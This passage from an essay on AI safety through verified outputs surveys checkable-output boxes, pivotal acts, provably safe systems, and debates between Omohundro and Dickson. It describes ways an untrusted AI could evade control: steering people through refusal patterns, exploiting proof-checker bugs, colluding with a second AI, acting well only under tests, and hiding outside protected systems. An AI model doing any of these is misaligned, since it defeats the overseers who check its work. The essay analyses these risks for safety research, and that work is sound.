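Bob accepts that this might be safe but calls it useless. When Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, he wants to know how the answer would save the world. Bob works on the theory of safe AI, where the hard part is deciding which theorems are worth proving. He thinks such a box would have put some areas of mathematics decades ahead, but his own field only a week or a month. Alice then suggests letting the AI propose theorems, but this would give it a wide choice of outputs again.

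Claude has since proved the statement Alice used as her example, and mathematicians accepted the result because checkers did. This shows that an AI can prove important theorems that people couldn't, which Alice had to assume. It doesn't show that her box would have been useful, because Anthropic released the whole proof. A single 1 from the box would have confirmed a statement that many mathematicians already assumed in their work.

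A reader of Christiano's post had asked what a proof of the hypothesis would make possible that assuming it did not. Others replied that the main benefit would be the ideas in the proof. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, led to major progress on a more general conjecture. Rubinstein and others are now looking for such ideas in Alpöge's proof. They can do this only because they have the full text, which the box withheld to keep its users safe.

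Bob's complaint is weaker for software, where people often know which theorem they want proved. A programmer who has written a program and a specification would gain a lot from a 1 confirming that they match. But if the AI also writes the program, it can choose any program that meets the specification, and the user has to run the one it chose.

### Whether a checkable output could be enough

Yudkowsky turned Bob's complaint into a general claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. AGI stands for *artificial general intelligence*, roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky argues that building a harmless AI is not enough, because another developer will build a dangerous one months later. He concludes that somebody must use AI for a *pivotal act*, an action powerful enough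 to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

If people could plan such an act themselves, Yudkowsky continues, they could carry it out now. The AI's plan must therefore rely on knowledge that people lack, so they can't work out all its consequences. He concludes that humans could not check any world-saving output before using it. He compares this to showing a correct design for an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could read it and still not understand why cold air comes out.

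Yudkowsky concludes too quickly that people who can't make a plan can't check it either. People have failed to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they could check one, because a checker has to establish only one stated property, not every consequence. His argument is stronger for acts that work through the physical world, where nobody has stated the property that matters. The world also may not need a single decisive act. Many checked improvements to computer security might together reduce the danger, though he would answer that none of them stops the next developer.

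*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a forum reply to the essay, tries to make Alice's box more useful without making it less safe. It fixes the false "no" in Christiano's scheme with interactive proofs, which can establish a "no" as well as a "yes". Before the search moves from solutions beginning with 00 to those beginning with 01, the AI has to prove that no solution begins with 00. If it refuses, the search stops. The AI can therefore supply only whichever of the shortest solutions comes first in order, or nothing.

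In principle, this works for any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though the post leaves open how much extra work the AI would have to do. According to the post, finding proofs, designing software to a specification and breaking codes all look possible, but none would be pivotal. Designing molecular machines would be pivotal, if somebody could describe mathematically what the machines should do.

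The AI can still choose when to refuse. If it can refuse any of 20 questions, it can produce more than a million patterns of answers and refusals, and use them to steer people towards a plan it prefers. The post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle. People could choose all their questions in advance, but they would already need to know a workable plan, which brings back Bob's objection.

### From proof-carrying code to guaranteed safe AI

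Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) extend Necula's proof-carrying code to AI in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, so people could check an AI's safety proofs without knowing whether it shares their goals. AI would discover the algorithms, write the code and prove it correct, while people kept control of the specification. AI would generally extract what a neural network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify.

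They also want hardware to enforce the proofs. Chips would run only code that came with a proof, and drones, factories and DNA synthesisers would check each action against a formal rule before carrying it out. In one of their examples, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. The plan would have to get past the design software, the chips, the synthesiser and the drones, each of which would require a proof of safety.

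The claim that no AI can prove a falsehood is true of mathematics, but people rely on a program to check proofs. Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture because its proof checker had a bug.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader approach with three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces auditable evidence that the AI meets the specification in that model. This evidence can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Necula and Lee's system had the same structure, with a model of the processor in place of a model of the world.

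Dalrymple and colleagues think such evidence is necessary because tests cover only the situations someone tried. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A million safe miles may not predict a self-driving car's safety if other drivers start behaving more aggressively around it. An AI that can recognise a test may behave well only during tests. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. A better theory of structures later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

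For a physical system, the certificate can be a quantity that always falls. Suppose a controller halves the error in a room's temperature every minute. The square of the error then falls at every step, so the error can never grow. A checker can confirm this from the equations of the model, no matter how the controller's designer found them. In a power grid, such a quantity is hard to find but much easier to check. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes that AI should search for the quantity and a small trusted checker should confirm the result.

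That document is the May 2026 plan for Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple launched the programme, and Nora Ammann later became its director. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. These demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI does. Ammann reports that timely international agreement on this has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

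The rapid progress of AI also changed the programme. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA dropped a planned machine-learning project because general AI models were likely to gain the same abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that project to tools for modelling and proof. It then cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that its earlier hope that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available had proved false. ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and on protecting code used by millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027.

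Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme develops ways for people to write and inspect them. She also says that the benefit of AI agents to people still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are. This qualifies Tegmark and Omohundro's argument, because although a proof's validity doesn't depend on who writes it, the agents would also help to draft models and specifications, and no proof can show that these match what people want.

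### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's answers

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody can model the physical world well enough to extend their guarantees to it. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out failures from bugs in the code, but not a short circuit in the computer or a problem with the landing. Dickson says that about half of Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

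One of Steve Omohundro's two answers in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have reliable models based on them. Another commenter doubted that this helps, because nobody could predict from those laws alone how water freezes under pressure. Engineers use a different approximation for each problem and rely on measurements to know when it works.

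Omohundro also answers that people can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. The history of checking supports this. LEDA's developers rewrote programs to produce certificates, and solver developers changed their solvers to write proofs. But Dickson's hardest example depends on the human body, which nobody can redesign.

That example is a proof that a given DNA sequence is harmless. Dickson argues that this would require simulating a virus and a whole human body over several years. A leading 2022 simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell, and the body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly compared the request to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

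One commenter called Dickson's version of the proposal a straw man, because Tegmark and Omohundro had asked for narrower guarantees, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make any pathogen on a list. Such a guarantee is far more practical, but it protects people only against the listed pathogens, and a more capable AI might design a new one.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine is the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit, and finding out could mean taking it apart. With a chatbot on a remote server, the user can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann also lists this as an open problem. The proofs of inference described earlier could show which model a server ran, but not that a physical machine matches its design.

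Omohundro and Dickson also disagreed about how much AI would help. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a PhD by 2026, and AI has since done better than that. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but did not expect it to help as much with models and specifications until it was far more capable than people. ARIA's move from physical systems to software suggests that models remain a bottleneck, since software already comes with a fairly exact description of what it does.

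### Solvers that search for flaws

Many older checkers were used on solvers whose mistakes were accidental. A flaw in the checker rarely mattered, because few wrong answers happened to trigger it. A solver that searches for the flaw can exploit it, as happened with the Collatz disproof, so years of catching ordinary mistakes are weak evidence that a checker is safe against such a solver.

In the discussion of Christiano's post, one commenter took one error per 10,000 lines as the standard for very good code. At that rate, a checker of 1,000 lines has roughly a 10% chance of containing an error. Another commenter said that bug-free proof checkers already existed, but the three faulty checkers that Philipp reported show how hard it is to know whether a checker is free of bugs.

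Some of the older systems faced attackers. Necula and Lee designed theirs to handle hostile code, and people have repeatedly broken the Linux verifier. These cases are the most relevant to checking a stronger AI's outputs, but most of the attackers were human, and a more capable AI would probably find flaws that they missed.

Some protections don't weaken as the solver improves. No solver can predict Freivalds' random vector without seeing it, and a correct soundness proof for a checker covers every possible certificate. A capable solver would therefore have more reason to attack the compiler, the hardware or the people around the checker.

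If nobody can write a formal checker, a second AI could check the answers, but the two AIs might cooperate. Yudkowsky suggests in the MIRI essay that one AI could approve another's harmful design in return for a share of the gains. A proof checker only applies fixed rules, so a solver cannot make such a deal with it.

### Tasks without a specification

The older checkers mostly worked on tasks that had an exact specification, such as sorting a list or compiling a program. People also want AI to give medical advice, plan research and run companies, and nobody has a formal definition of doing these things well.

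Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even harm and causation are difficult to define formally. They suggest using several specifications at once, or learning a range of them. But a specification that an AI has learned is another output that somebody needs to check, and they can only check it against what people meant.

The forum post *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* proposes asking an untrusted AI for small programs that people can verify, then using these to verify larger ones. A commenter replied that finding the right specification is one of the hardest parts of formal verification, and that this task seems especially hard to hand over to an unfriendly AI.

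Specifications that look simple can also leave things out. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But the proof would depend on which kinds of access the model includes. The Spectre attacks read secret data through timing effects that most models had left out. The specification would also allow a thief to log in with a stolen password, because the password is still valid.

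A rule of accepting only checked outputs would therefore rule out much of what makes general AI valuable. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but says this can't compete with general AI as a replacement for it. A developer that followed the rule would lose business to competitors that didn't, which may help explain why agreement on gatekeepers has been hard to reach.

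### Harm that bypasses the checker

A SAT solver normally affects its users only through its answer and its proof, so checking both guards against nearly all the harm it could do. An AI agent may also have access to the internet, company accounts and people who read its messages, and even a perfect checker has no effect on what the agent does through these. In Christiano's thought experiment, the bottle blocks these other routes, and the filter deals only with what remains. Lean users already face a small version of this problem, because a malicious file can attack the computer that compiles it before the kernel has checked anything.

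Proofs about a program's own behaviour don't remove the problem. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of proof-carrying code gave two examples. A supplier can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. But a proof that the program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, even through normal-looking requests, would have to cover every system the program might contact.

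Omohundro's solution is to secure the other systems. If the servers, chips and cryptography have their own proofs, a harmful request fails no matter who sends it. He expects the transition to be dangerous because older systems will stay in use for years.

Another commenter objected that a hostile AI could avoid the protected systems and build its own machines underground or in space. Omohundro agreed that hidden AIs could be a huge problem. His long-term designs require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, which would take nearly worldwide agreement. Necula and Lee's host could protect itself without such agreement by refusing to run programs that came without a proof.
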